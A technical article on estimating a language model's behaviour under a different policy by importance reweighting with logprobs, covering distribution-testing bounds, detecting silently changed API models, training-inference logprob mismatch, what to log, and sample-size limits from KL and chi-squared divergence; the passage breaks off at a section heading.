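A list of the most probable tokens is often enough to estimate probabilities at a lower temperature, but not at a higher one. Suppose the top 20 tokens hold 98% of the probability, with 0.70 on the first and 0.001 on the twentieth. Temperature 0.5 squares each probability before normalizing, so all the unlisted tokens together add at most 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 to a normalizing sum of at least 0.49. Temperature 2 takes square roots, so the listed tokens contribute about 3 at most, while the unlisted ones could contribute anything from 0.6 to 51 with a vocabulary the size of Llama-3's.

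Scoring access at the new temperature also works, provided that the interface applies the temperature before it reports the logprobs.

### Targets defined by a reward

Some target policies need no logprobs at all. The earlier target, which doubled a response's probability for every point in its rating, is one case of a more general form:

π(y|x) = μ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, and a smaller β makes the reward count for more. The scale factor Z(x) cancels as before, so we can use exp(r/β) as the weight and need only samples from μ and their rewards.

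This target matters because it is the ideal outcome of a common form of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, typically looks for the policy with the highest mean reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model μ. Substituting the definition of π shows that for any policy q,

mean reward under q − β × KL(q‖μ) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(q‖π)

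Only the last term depends on q, and it is best when KL(q‖π) is zero, which means that q is π.

Samples from the starting model can therefore be used to estimate what ideal training would produce, before any training. Suppose 20% of its answers are good, good answers have reward 1 and the rest 0, and β is 0.5. Good answers get a weight of e² = 7.39 and the others a weight of 1, so the rate of good answers under π is 0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) = 65%. KL(π‖μ) can also be estimated without any logprobs, though it normally needs them from two models. It equals the mean reward under π divided by β, minus log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over μ's samples. Here Z(x) is 2.28, so the KL divergence is 1.30 − 0.82, or about 0.47 nats.

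Similarly, if a service filters responses by regenerating until a classifier accepts one, rejected responses have zero weight and accepted ones all have the same weight. A plain average over the accepted samples therefore estimates the average under the filtered policy.

The entropy of π still requires μ's logprobs, because −log π contains −log μ. With a small β, a few of the highest-rated samples may carry almost all the weight. Real training only approximates the ideal target, so the trained model is a different policy, and estimating how often it misbehaves requires its own samples or probabilities.

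### Limits proved in distribution testing

Distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how much data an algorithm needs to learn a property of an unknown distribution over n outcomes. It precisely defines several kinds of access that closely match some of the levels above.

Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, compare algorithms that only draw samples with algorithms that have "dual access", which can also submit any outcome and receive its probability, as with scoring access. *Big Data on the Rise* (2015) credits this model to Batu and colleagues' 2005 work on entropy, among others. Probability-revealing samples are an intermediate level of access, where each outcome arrives with its probability, like a response with its logprobs. *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022)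 attributes that model to Onak and Sun.

Conditional sampling is a different extension, in which the algorithm chooses a set of outcomes and draws only from that set. Two early papers on it are *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (2012) and *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012). A language model that continues a supplied prefix offers a limited version, in which the set is all texts that begin with that prefix.

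The following table gives the amount of data each task needs in the worst case, ignoring constant factors, according to Canonne and Rubinfeld. Distance means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

| Task | Samples only | Dual access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the entropy to within Δ | n / log n (for fixed Δ) | at most log²(n/Δ) / Δ² |
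| Decide whether two unknown distributions are equal or at least ε apart | the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε² | 1/ε |
| Estimate the distance between two distributions to within ε | at least n / log n (for fixed ε) | 1/ε² |
| Estimate the number of possible outcomes to within εn | n / log n (for fixed ε) | 1/ε² |

Conditional samples also make it much easier to decide whether two distributions are equal. The number of samples needed grows roughly as (log n)⁵/ε⁴.

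Valiant and Valiant proved the n/log n result for entropy. *Unified Sample-Optimal Property Estimation in Near-Linear Time* (2019) adds the dependence on the error ε, with a lower bound of order n/(ε log n). For a language model, n is the number of possible responses. With Llama-3's vocabulary and responses of 250 tokens, n is about 10¹²⁷⁷, so the sample-only requirement exceeds 10¹²⁷³ responses. *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy* (2015) shows that if the number of samples is n raised to any fixed power below 1, an estimator that always returns zero is close to the best possible in the worst case.

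With dual access, the formula gives a sample size of about nine million responses for an error of 1 nat. Even this number is pessimistic, because the formula allows for the widest possible variation in logprobs. The toy policy above needs only 87 responses for a standard error of 1 nat.

The contrast is similar for strings of m bits, where n is 2ᵐ. *Testing Distributions of Huge Objects* (2022) proves that deciding whether a distribution over these strings is uniform takes at least 2^(cm) samples, for any c below one half, if the tolerance is small enough. For m = 200, this bound approaches 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, as c approaches one half. *A Scalable Shannon Entropy Estimator* (2022) can estimate entropy to within a given percentage using a number of samples proportional to m, if it can draw conditional samples and see their probabilities.

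Entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which response has which probability. For such properties, querying outcomes that never appeared in the sample helps little when n is huge, because almost any outcome picked blindly has a negligible probability. The misbehaviour rate under another policy does depend on which response has which probability, so reweighting needs scoring access to π.

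All these lower bounds apply to arbitrary distributions. Gao and colleagues point out that language models are more regular, because they usually give substantial probability to only a few tokens at each position. A text-only method that uses this regularity can do much better than the bounds suggest.

### The value of logprobs for detecting a changed model

Deciding whether two distributions are equal is useful in practice because providers sometimes change a model without telling its users. Responses logged over several months from one endpoint (an address where a provider serves a model) may therefore come from several policies.

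Gao and colleagues test for such changes using text alone. They collect responses from a trusted copy of the model and from the endpoint, then count how often two responses to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If matches are clearly more common within each set than between them, the policies differ. Counting identical responses could in principle detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no duplicates.

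The test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% on models with compressed weights and models with a hidden watermark in their word choices, using about ten 50-token responses to each of 25 prompts. Of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models tested in the summer of 2024, 11 differed detectably from the published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer official models. One such service's GPT-5 failed the test on two benchmarks. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

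In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use logprobs instead. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. They compare averages over ten requests to each model version, because identical requests return slightly different logprobs.

They made 290 altered versions of five open models, many with only tiny changes. They compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. Guessing would give 0.5. Logprob tracking reached 0.915 and the text test 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for a year would cost $0.14 with logprobs and $146 with the text test.

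Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

Part of the thousandfold difference reflects the design of the text test. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, also use text alone, but they pick prompts for which the model's top two next tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a tiny change to the model can break such a tie and alter the output. To find these prompts, they send each random input three times and keep those that produce more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tried. The method detects changes about as well as logprob methods do, at a thirtieth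 of the cost of the next best text-only method.

A good choice of prompts can therefore replace logprobs for detecting a change, but not for reweighting, which depends on how much the probability of each response changed.

### What outside users and evaluators can get

The logprob-tracking paper gives the best available count of interfaces that return logprobs. In 2025, it tested all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. Fireworks and Azure returned the top 5 tokens at each position, xAI returned the top 8, and the others returned the top 20. The models with logprobs included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

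Support can change without much notice. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 series requests made through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own interface. User reports conflict on whether OpenAI's GPT-5 series and recent Gemini models return logprobs, so a test request is worth sending before planning a study around them.

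These figures cover logprobs on a model's own output, not scoring access. An outside user can generally treat a model that returns only these logprobs as the sampling policy but not as the target. If the interface also continues a supplied prefix, the user can partly work around this by scoring a text with one request per token, as long as each token is among the listed alternatives.

Providers have a reason to be cautious. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that logprobs can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. They nevertheless propose giving them to outside evaluators, as part of a scheme with three levels:

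- AL1 allows sampling from the model, from checkpoints saved during training and from a version without harmlessness training. It also includes the model's reasoning text.
- AL2 adds the logprobs of output tokens, control over the sampling algorithm, and fine-tuning.
- AL3 adds activations, gradients and logits, the raw scores from which the software computes the next-token distribution.

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies today.

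AL1 would give an evaluator useful samples for off-policy estimation but no way to reweight them. A version of the model without harmlessness training probably gives dangerous answers more often than the deployed model, but the evaluator would have no probabilities from either. AL2 would add the sampling policy's logprobs. The evaluator would also need the deployed model's logprobs for the same samples, and AL2's list doesn't explicitly include scoring submitted text. Adding this would be a modest extension, since scoring returns one logprob per token and many providers already return the top 20.

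## Why the sampler's own log-probabilities must be recorded

An importance weight divides by μ(y|x) to cancel the frequency with which the sampler produces y. This works only if the denominator is the probability with which the software actually drew the response. If a researcher divides by some other value μ′(y|x), the ordinary estimate tends to

Σ_y μ(y|x) × [π(y|x) / μ′(y|x)] × f(x, y) = mean under π of [μ(y|x) / μ′(y|x)] × f(x, y)

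Each response's weight is then wrong by a factor of μ/μ′. In the A/B/C example, the sampler produces C with probability 0.01. Using 0.02 as the denominator would halve C's weight and give an estimated rate of 5% instead of 10%, however large the sample.

Long responses make this worse because the errors in the token logprobs add up. A constant error of 0.001 per token changes the weight of a 1,000-token response by a factor of e¹ = 2.7. Independent errors with mean zero partly cancel. If their standard deviation is 0.01 per token, their sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000 = 0.32, so the weight is typically off by a factor of about 1.4.

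Independent errors unrelated to the scores mainly add noise, and only a little in this example. A constant error is more harmful when responses differ in length. If each token's denominator logprob is 0.001 too low, the weight of a 1,500-token response is inflated 2.7 times as much as that of a 500-token one, and self-normalisation doesn't remove the difference. This shifts the estimate towards the scores of the longer responses.

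If a team keeps only the texts, scoring them later with the old model may not recover the original logprobs, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### The same weights in different software

Reinforcement learning systems usually run one set of weights in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron processes them and updates the weights. Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) showed that the two engines can compute very different probabilities for the same token. With the same copy of Qwen2.5-32B, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 and FSDP gave them a probability of 0. Their work is usually cited for this gap, although *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early attempt to reduce it by computing the model's last layer at higher precision.

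The disagreement comes from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Engines add in different orders for speed, and the order can change with the number of requests in progress. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, is coarse. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, an older format of the same size. Two engines that both store results in BF16 can still disagree if one rounds an intermediate result and the other keeps it at higher precision, as *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains.

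Commercial interfaces also differ in precision. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred from returned logprobs that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. BF16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding could move a single logit by up to about 0.06 from the value that more precise software would keep.

The average gap per token is small. *Relax* (2026) reports a mean absolute difference of 0.0122 nats between Megatron's and SGLang's log-probabilities for Qwen3-4B in BF16, and 0.0016 in FP16. Even if the errors are independent with mean zero, the two probabilities of a 1,000-token response would typically differ by a factor of about 1.5 or more in BF16 and about 1.05 or more in FP16. When Qi and colleagues rescored a small reasoning model's answers to competition mathematics problems, the gap for whole responses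 grew with length and was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

For a few tokens, the difference is far larger than average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) studies the gap with VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces FSDP's probabilities bit for bit by using the same model code and fixing the order of additions. With ordinary vLLM and Qwen3-1.7B, the mean difference in each training batch was small, but the largest came close to 1.0 nats. One such token changes the weight of its whole response by a factor of 2.7. In a response from Qwen3-8B, the two engines agreed closely on most tokens but differed at one position on which token was most likely. After "The problem states", the most likely continuation was "that" in vLLM and a colon and a line break in FSDP.

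The same study trained models with each engine under otherwise identical settings. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the training reward in the vLLM run fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the VeXact run reached 0.753. The study also compared two sources for the denominator with Qwen3-1.7B. The reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it eventually fell to almost zero when the training engine recomputed the denominator, and to about 0.4 when the denominator came from vLLM's recorded values.

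Recording was therefore better than recomputing, but the training run still failed. According to the study, this happened because the training engine still computes the numerator and the gradient, so it improves its own version of the policy, which differs from the version that vLLM runs. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of token logprobs moved in the wrong direction after an update. In an evaluation, the numerator should likewise come from the software that will serve the target policy, because otherwise the estimate describes a slightly different policy.

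The gap is wider in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. A tiny rounding difference can switch a token to another expert. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored about 12 million tokens with each of two models, one ordinary and one mixture-of-experts, using identical weights in both engines. The gap in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), exceeded 1 for 0.028% of the tokens in the ordinary model and 1.13% in the mixture-of-experts model, where the largest gap was 19.4. The two engines chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions.

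The same shift in log-odds matters much less when the model is confident. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.5, a log-odds shift of 1 towards it changes the token's ratio from 1 to 1.86. At a probability of 0.99, the same shift changes the ratio to only 1.02. The following figures are for the mixture-of-experts model.

| Probability of the sampled token | Share of tokens | Typical difference in logprob |
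|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 23% | 0.115 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 19% | 0.040 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 16% | 0.0064 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 13% | 0.0007 |
| Above 0.999 | 29% | 0.00001 |

Most of the error therefore arises where the model is unsure what to write, so it should be larger in creative text than in routine code. A researcher with old logs usually doesn't control both programs, but someone who does can remove the error entirely. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports identical probabilities for every token after aligning vLLM's arithmetic on four processors with FSDP's.

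### Logprobs from before top-p or temperature

Recorded logprobs can also be wrong if they come from the model's original distribution but the software sampled from a modified one. If top-p keeps tokens with a total probability of S, a kept token whose original probability was p is sampled with probability p/S. Using p as the denominator overstates the weight by a factor of 1/S at every position. If S is 97% on average, the weight for a 200-token sample is too large by a factor of 1/0.97²⁰⁰, or about 440.

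In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) measured a mean kept mass of 0.99 for a 2-billion-parameter model, keeping the top 20 tokens and then applying a top-p threshold of 0.95. Even this mild cut changes the probability of a 200-token sample by a typical factor of at least 7.5. They also note that vLLM returns the logprobs from before the cut by default. Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM to obtain the probabilities it used for sampling.

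A single correction factor can't repair such a log because S is close to 1 where the model is confident and lower elsewhere. The error therefore favours responses with many uncertain passages.

Using the wrong logprobs also hides a failure of the support condition. Suppose the target is a model with no cut-off, the sampler is the same model with top-p, and S is 0.97 at every position. With the original probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator, every response has a weight of 1, as if the policies were identical. The correct weight of a 200-token response is 0.97²⁰⁰ = 0.0023. The mean weight is far below 1 because only 0.23% of the target's 200-token responses consist entirely of tokens that the sampler can draw, and reweighting cannot recover the others.

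*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The first applies the sampler's truncation to the target policy too, which changes the policy under study. The second samples without truncation, at temperature 1.0 with top-p at 1.0 and no top-k limit. The second is simpler for data that someone may want to reweight later.

Reconstructing the sampler's truncation afterwards is risky. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the sets of kept tokens with the training engine, rounding left about 0.06% of the sampled tokens outside them. If such tokens occur independently, 45% of 1,000-token responses contain at least one. The recomputed probability of each of those responses, which is the denominator of its importance weight, would be zero even though the sampler produced the response.

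Temperature causes a similar error. In the three-token example, temperature 0.5 raises A's probability from 0.70 to 0.91 and lowers C's from 0.10 to 0.02. Logging the original probabilities therefore overstates A's weight by a factor of 1.3 and understates C's by a factor of 5.4. The sampled token's logprob alone isn't enough to convert between the original and temperature-adjusted probabilities.

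These mistakes occur in working systems. Wang and colleagues surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed the sampler used in training, 7 sampled from a modified distribution without correcting for it.

### Re-split text, updated models and hidden prompts

A model can write the same text with different tokens. Suppose it can produce "unlikely" as one token with probability 0.20, or as "un" and then "likely" with probability 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. If the sampler produced the two tokens and the log kept only the text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) would probably return the single token. The recomputed denominator would then be about 67 times too large. The later tokens would also have a different prefix, which can change their probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement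 Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends passing on the token ids, the numbers by which the model identifies its tokens, instead of the decoded text.

Recomputation also fails if the provider has changed the model since it produced the responses, as apparently happened with many of the endpoints in the monitoring studies. The recomputed denominators are then too small on average, on the log scale, and the weights too large. This is because the average difference between the old model μ's logprob and the new model's, over responses from μ, is KL(μ‖new), which is never negative. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, or a factor of 7.4 in the weights.

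In training, where the old weights are usually still available, one extra score can separate this cause from rounding. Li and colleagues use the training engine to score each sampled token at the sampler's old weights. The difference between this score and the sampler's own logprob is numerical error, and the difference between this score and the current model's logprob comes from the updates. In their runs, the numerical error stayed roughly constant while the difference from the updates grew. Qi and colleagues estimate that such an extra pass through the model adds about 25% to the compute used in training.

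A provider's hidden system prompt has much the same effect as a model update. Suppose the prompt lowers the probability that a response begins with "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.05. A researcher who rescores the responses without the prompt will use a denominator 12 times too large for every response that begins with that word.

Logprobs recorded at sampling reflect the hidden prompt and whichever model version was running. They remain valid denominators for importance weights even if the researcher never learns what the prompt contained or the prompt changed between requests.

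### Hidden reasoning

As noted earlier, the probability of a visible answer a is a sum over too many reasoning texts r to compute. The solution is to treat the reasoning and the answer as one response and use their joint probability:

w(r, a) = [π(r|x) × π(a|x, r)] / [μ(r|x) × μ(a|x, r)]

The score f can still depend on the answer alone. This weight, averaged over the reasoning texts with which the sampler reaches a given answer, equals π(a|x)/μ(a|x), so the estimate is correct without summing over reasoning texts.

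The logprobs of the answer tokens alone are not enough because they are conditional on the reasoning the sampler wrote. If there are only two possible reasoning texts and two policies differ only in how often they write each one, the answer tokens have the same logprobs under both policies given either text, so those logprobs cannot show how the policies differ.

| Reasoning | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Chance of a bad answer | Joint weight |
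|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| r₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 |

The sampler gives a bad answer 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, and the target does so 50% of the time. Both policies have the same answer probabilities given the reasoning, so weights computed from the answer tokens alone are always 1 and the estimate stays at 18%. Joint weights, computed from the reasoning and answer tokens together, give 0.09 × 0.56 + 0.09 × 5 = 50%.

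When a model reasons before answering, the log has to contain the reasoning tokens and their logprobs. A provider's summary of the reasoning can't replace them, because the sampler didn't draw the summary's tokens before the answer. The reasoning can also be much longer than the answer, so small logprob errors can add up. Over 5,000 tokens, a constant error of 0.001 per token changes the computed probability of the sequence by a factor of about 150.

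Joint weights have their own support problem. If the target answers without reasoning, it gives zero probability to every sampled pair that contains reasoning, so all the weights are zero even if the two models often give the same visible answers.

### When the logprobs are missing

If the sampler's probabilities are lost, one can try to estimate them from its outputs. Hanna, Niekum and Stone studied this for sequences of decisions in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018). They fitted a policy to the logged actions by maximum likelihood, choosing the policy that made those actions most probable, and used its probabilities as the denominators of the importance weights for the same data.

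Surprisingly, the fitted probabilities often gave a smaller error than the true ones, because they correct for chance variation in how often each action is drawn. In the A/B/C example, suppose C appears 13 times in 1,000 draws instead of the expected 10. With the true denominator of 0.01, each C has a weight of 10 and the estimated rate is 13%. The fitted denominator is 0.013, which lowers the weight to 7.7 and gives exactly 10%. For a single decision, using fitted probabilities amounts to averaging the observed scores for each action, then weighting those averages by π's known probabilities.

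This works only if the policy is fitted to the same data. In a small grid world, a policy fitted to separate data did worse than the true probabilities when samples were few. Hanna and colleagues also prove that if the family of policies being fitted contains the true one, the estimate converges to the right value and its variance in large samples is no higher than with the true probabilities. The estimate is biased in small samples.

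The tests with neural networks were less clear-cut. With 400 simulated robot runs per estimate, using the fitted policy reduced the error on one task, but the improvement on another was not statistically significant. As fitting continued, the network gave the observed actions higher probabilities, which shrank the weights and moved the estimates from too high to too low.

Long texts are an extreme case of this overfitting. In a log of a million long responses, each probably appears once, so counting gives each a probability of one in a million. The weighted sum then includes only the target's probabilities for those exact responses. If each is about 10⁻⁶⁰, the estimated rate cannot exceed about 10⁻⁵⁴.

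A surrogate language model trained on the sampler's outputs would at least generalise to unseen text, but its small errors would multiply at every token. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the bias from a wrongly estimated sampling policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the true probability at each step is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.495, the importance weight after 200 steps is about 7.5 times its correct value.

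If a surrogate q has a KL divergence from the sampler of 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a 200-token response is 10 nats, and a typical weight is too large by a factor of about 22,000. Self-normalisation would remove a factor common to all responses, but the error varies between them. If the log of the error is roughly normal, its standard deviation is √(2 × 10) ≈ 4.5 nats, or a factor of nearly 90. The researcher can't check the divergence from the texts alone, because the surrogate's mean negative log-probability estimates the sum of the divergence and the sampler's unknown entropy.

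Estimating missing log-probabilities is more promising when few quantities are unknown. If the responses are single letters on a multiple-choice test, the frequency of each letter may be enough. If a team still has the exact model and has lost only the temperature, it can estimate the temperature from thousands of sampled tokens, although rounding differences will remain between the recomputed log-probabilities and the originals.

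### What to log

The sampler has all the necessary information at the moment it draws a token, so it is best to save the following then:

- The token ids of the whole prompt and response, including the system prompt, any reasoning and the end token.
- The logprob of each sampled token under the distribution from which the software drew it, after temperature and any cut-off.
- The decoding settings in the order in which the software applied them, with the length limit and whether the response reached it.
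- The exact model version, together with the engine's version and number format.

The log should also include responses the team later discards. Li and colleagues point out that filtering by reward, or delaying long responses, makes the contents of a batch depend on the outcome. The remaining responses are no longer a plain sample from the recorded distribution.

If the interface returns only the model's original logprobs, these equal the sampler's own, apart from rounding, when sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Storage is rarely an obstacle. At four bytes for each token id and four for each logprob, a million responses of 200 tokens take 1.6 gigabytes.

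## How precision falls as the two policies move apart

Even when the log contains the right probabilities, reweighting may need more samples than anyone can collect. The more π and μ differ, the more uneven the weights become, so the estimate depends mostly on a few responses. Chi-squared divergence determines the variance, and KL divergence roughly indicates the minimum number of samples needed for a usable estimate.

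### Chi-squared divergence and effective sample size

For one prompt, the variance of the ordinary estimate is the variance of w × f under μ, divided by n. If f is 1 for every response, only the variance of the weight remains, and this is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖μ) = variance of w under μ = Σ_y π(y|x)² / μ(y|x) − 1

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) uses this case as a reference point because the mean squared error of the average weight is exactly χ²/n. In the A/B/C example, the sum is 0.50²/0.90 + 0.40²/0.09 + 0.10²/0.01 = 3.06, so χ² is 2.06.

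For other scores, it helps to rewrite the variance as a mean under π. In large samples, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is

(mean under π of w × (f − θ)²) / n

The mean of w under π is 1 + χ². If the weights are uncorrelated with (f − θ)² under π, the expression becomes (1 + χ²) times the variance of f under π, divided by n. On-policy sampling has the same variance without the factor of 1 + χ². This gives the usual definition:

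effective sample size = n / (1 + χ²)

In the example, 1,000 samples from μ count as 1,000/3.06 ≈ 327 samples from π. But this calculation leaves out the score, and the number of samples from π that would actually give the same precision depends heavily on what we want to estimate.

| Quantity | On-policy samples that 1,000 from μ are worth, ordinary estimator | Same, self-normalised estimator |
|---|---|---|
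| Rate of A | 9,000 | 327 |
| Rate of B | 148 | 284 |
| Rate of C | 91 | 108 |

The effective sample size is exactly right for the self-normalised rate of A, because A has probability one half under π, so (f − θ)² is the same for every response. For the rate of C, it is more than three times too high, because C has both the largest weight and the largest (f − θ)², which makes the two strongly correlated.

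The effective sample size can also understate precision. When C had probability 0.001 under π and 0.10 under μ, χ² was only 0.11, and 1,000 samples had an effective sample size of about 900. But for the rate of C, the ordinary estimator was as precise with those samples as an estimate from about 111,000 on-policy samples.

Since χ² is usually unknown, software estimates the effective sample size from the sampled weights, as (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²). This estimate can be too high if the sample misses the largest weights.

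### The exp(KL) threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis find that the estimate is likely to be close to the truth with about exp(KL(π‖μ)) samples, provided that the log-weights of responses drawn from π cluster around their mean, which is KL(π‖μ) by definition.

Suppose almost every response π generates has a log-weight close to 10 nats. Each then has a weight of about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so μ generates it about 22,000 times less often than π does. These responses hold nearly all of π's probability, so μ generates one of them about once in 22,000 draws. A set of 1,000 samples has a 4% chance of containing any. If it contains none, it consists of responses that π hardly ever generates, and the average weight is far below 1. A set of 2.2 million samples contains about a hundred of the high-weight responses, which brings the average weight close to 1.

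The theorem makes this precise. Write L for KL(π‖μ), and let the probabilities below refer to responses drawn from π.

- With n = exp(L + t) samples, the mean absolute error of the ordinary estimate is at most the root mean square of f under π, times e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2).
- With n = exp(L − t) samples and f = 1 for every response, the chance that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

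The upper bound comes from setting aside the responses with log w above L + t/2. If they are rare under π, leaving them out changes the answer little. The remaining responses have weights of at most exp(L + t/2), so for scores between 0 and 1 the variance of their contribution is at most exp(L + t/2)/n = e^(−t/2), and the standard deviation is at most e^(−t/4).

For the lower bound, a response drawn from μ has log w above L − t/2 with probability at most exp(−L + t/2). The probability that exp(L − t) draws include at least one such response is therefore at most exp(−t/2).

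The bounds are too loose for choosing a sample size. Bringing e^(−t/4) down to 5% takes 160,000 times as many samples as exp(L), and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds. The theorem is also uninformative when the policies are close. In the A/B/C example, KL(π‖μ) is 0.53 nats, so exp(KL) is 1.7 samples, and the standard error is a much better guide.

When the sample is smaller than the threshold, the ordinary estimate is usually too low, but occasionally a response with an enormous weight makes it far too high. To show how the self-normalised estimate fails, Chatterjee and Diaconis consider a score that is 1 for low-weight responses and 0 for the rest. Its true mean is close to zero because π rarely produces low-weight responses. But a sample below the threshold usually contains only low-weight responses, and the estimate is then exactly 1. Similarly,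 the estimated rate of a misbehaviour that is common under π but very rare under μ would probably be zero.

Sanz-Alonso derives a similar minimum sample size without assuming that the log-weights cluster. The KL divergence of n normalised weights from equal weights is at most log n, reached when one sample has all the weight. So n samples can't represent a target whose KL divergence from the sampling policy is much more than log n. With fewer than roughly exp(KL) samples, there is at least an even chance that the average weight is clearly too high or that the estimated mean log-weight is clearly wrong. The proof covers only the ordinary estimator.

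### Why a count based on variance can be far larger

Under π, the mean of log w is KL(π‖μ) and the mean of w is 1 + χ², so exp(KL) is never larger than 1 + χ². The gap can be very large because a few extreme weights raise the mean of w much more than the mean of log w.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with binomial distributions, which we can read as a simple kind of text. Each response is 100 tokens long, and each token is either "a" or "b". The sampling policy μ generates "a" with probability 0.5, and π generates it with probability 0.7. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so exp(KL) is about 3,700, but 1 + χ² is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million.

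Responses with at least 85 a's account for about half of those 2.8 million, and so for much of the variance. Even π produces such a response only about once in 2,500 times, so leaving them all out would change the mean of a score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.0004.

However, 3,700 samples aren't really enough here. More than half of π's responses have at least 70 a's, yet 86% of sets of 3,700 samples from μ would contain no such response. The threshold is blurred because the log-weights have a standard deviation of 3.9 nats under π, a factor of 48 in the weight. With longer responses, this spread grows more slowly than the KL divergence, so the theorem becomes more accurate in relative terms on the log scale.

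The variance can be infinite even when the KL divergence is small. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the target and sampling distributions are both normal, with variances 1 and 1/2. Extreme values are much rarer under the sampler, so their weights grow without limit and χ² is infinite. The KL divergence between the two is only 0.15 nats.

The earlier example, in which two policies differ only in their chance of stopping, is similar. The variance is infinite, but KL(π‖μ) is 0.37 nats. The reweighted estimate still converges, and its typical error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.47) instead of the usual n^(−0.5). In this case infinite variance does little harm, except that it makes the usual standard error meaningless.

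Sanz-Alonso therefore suggests a different effective sample size when the variance is infinite. This size is n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. For a large sample in the A/B/C example, this gives 587 out of 1,000 instead of 327.

He also explains how both counts can be necessary. About χ² samples are necessary if the estimate has to be accurate for every score with a finite mean square under μ. When χ² is finite, those scores include the weight itself. A misbehaviour rate is easier to estimate because its score can't exceed 1.

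Chi-squared divergence is hard to estimate by simulation, as one of Sanz-Alonso's examples shows. The sampler and target are normal distributions with variance 1, and their means are 0 and 3.5. He estimated χ² from 100 million simulated values and reported a necessary sample size of about 10,000. The exact divergence is exp(3.5²) − 1, or about 209,000, which would require about 173,000 samples. Half of the mean squared weight comes from values above 7, which the sampler produces about once in 800 billion draws, so the simulation probably missed them.

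*Beyond exponential tilting* also studies rare events caused by random noise, using a standard sampler that shifts the centre of the noise to the most likely point at which the event occurs. In this case, the KL count and the variance count grow at the same rate as the noise gets weaker. If the boundary of the event is flat, the KL count is 2/e, or about 74%, of the variance count for a relative error of 100%. With some curved boundaries, however, the variance count grows without limit while the KL count stays finite.

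### Growth with the length of a response

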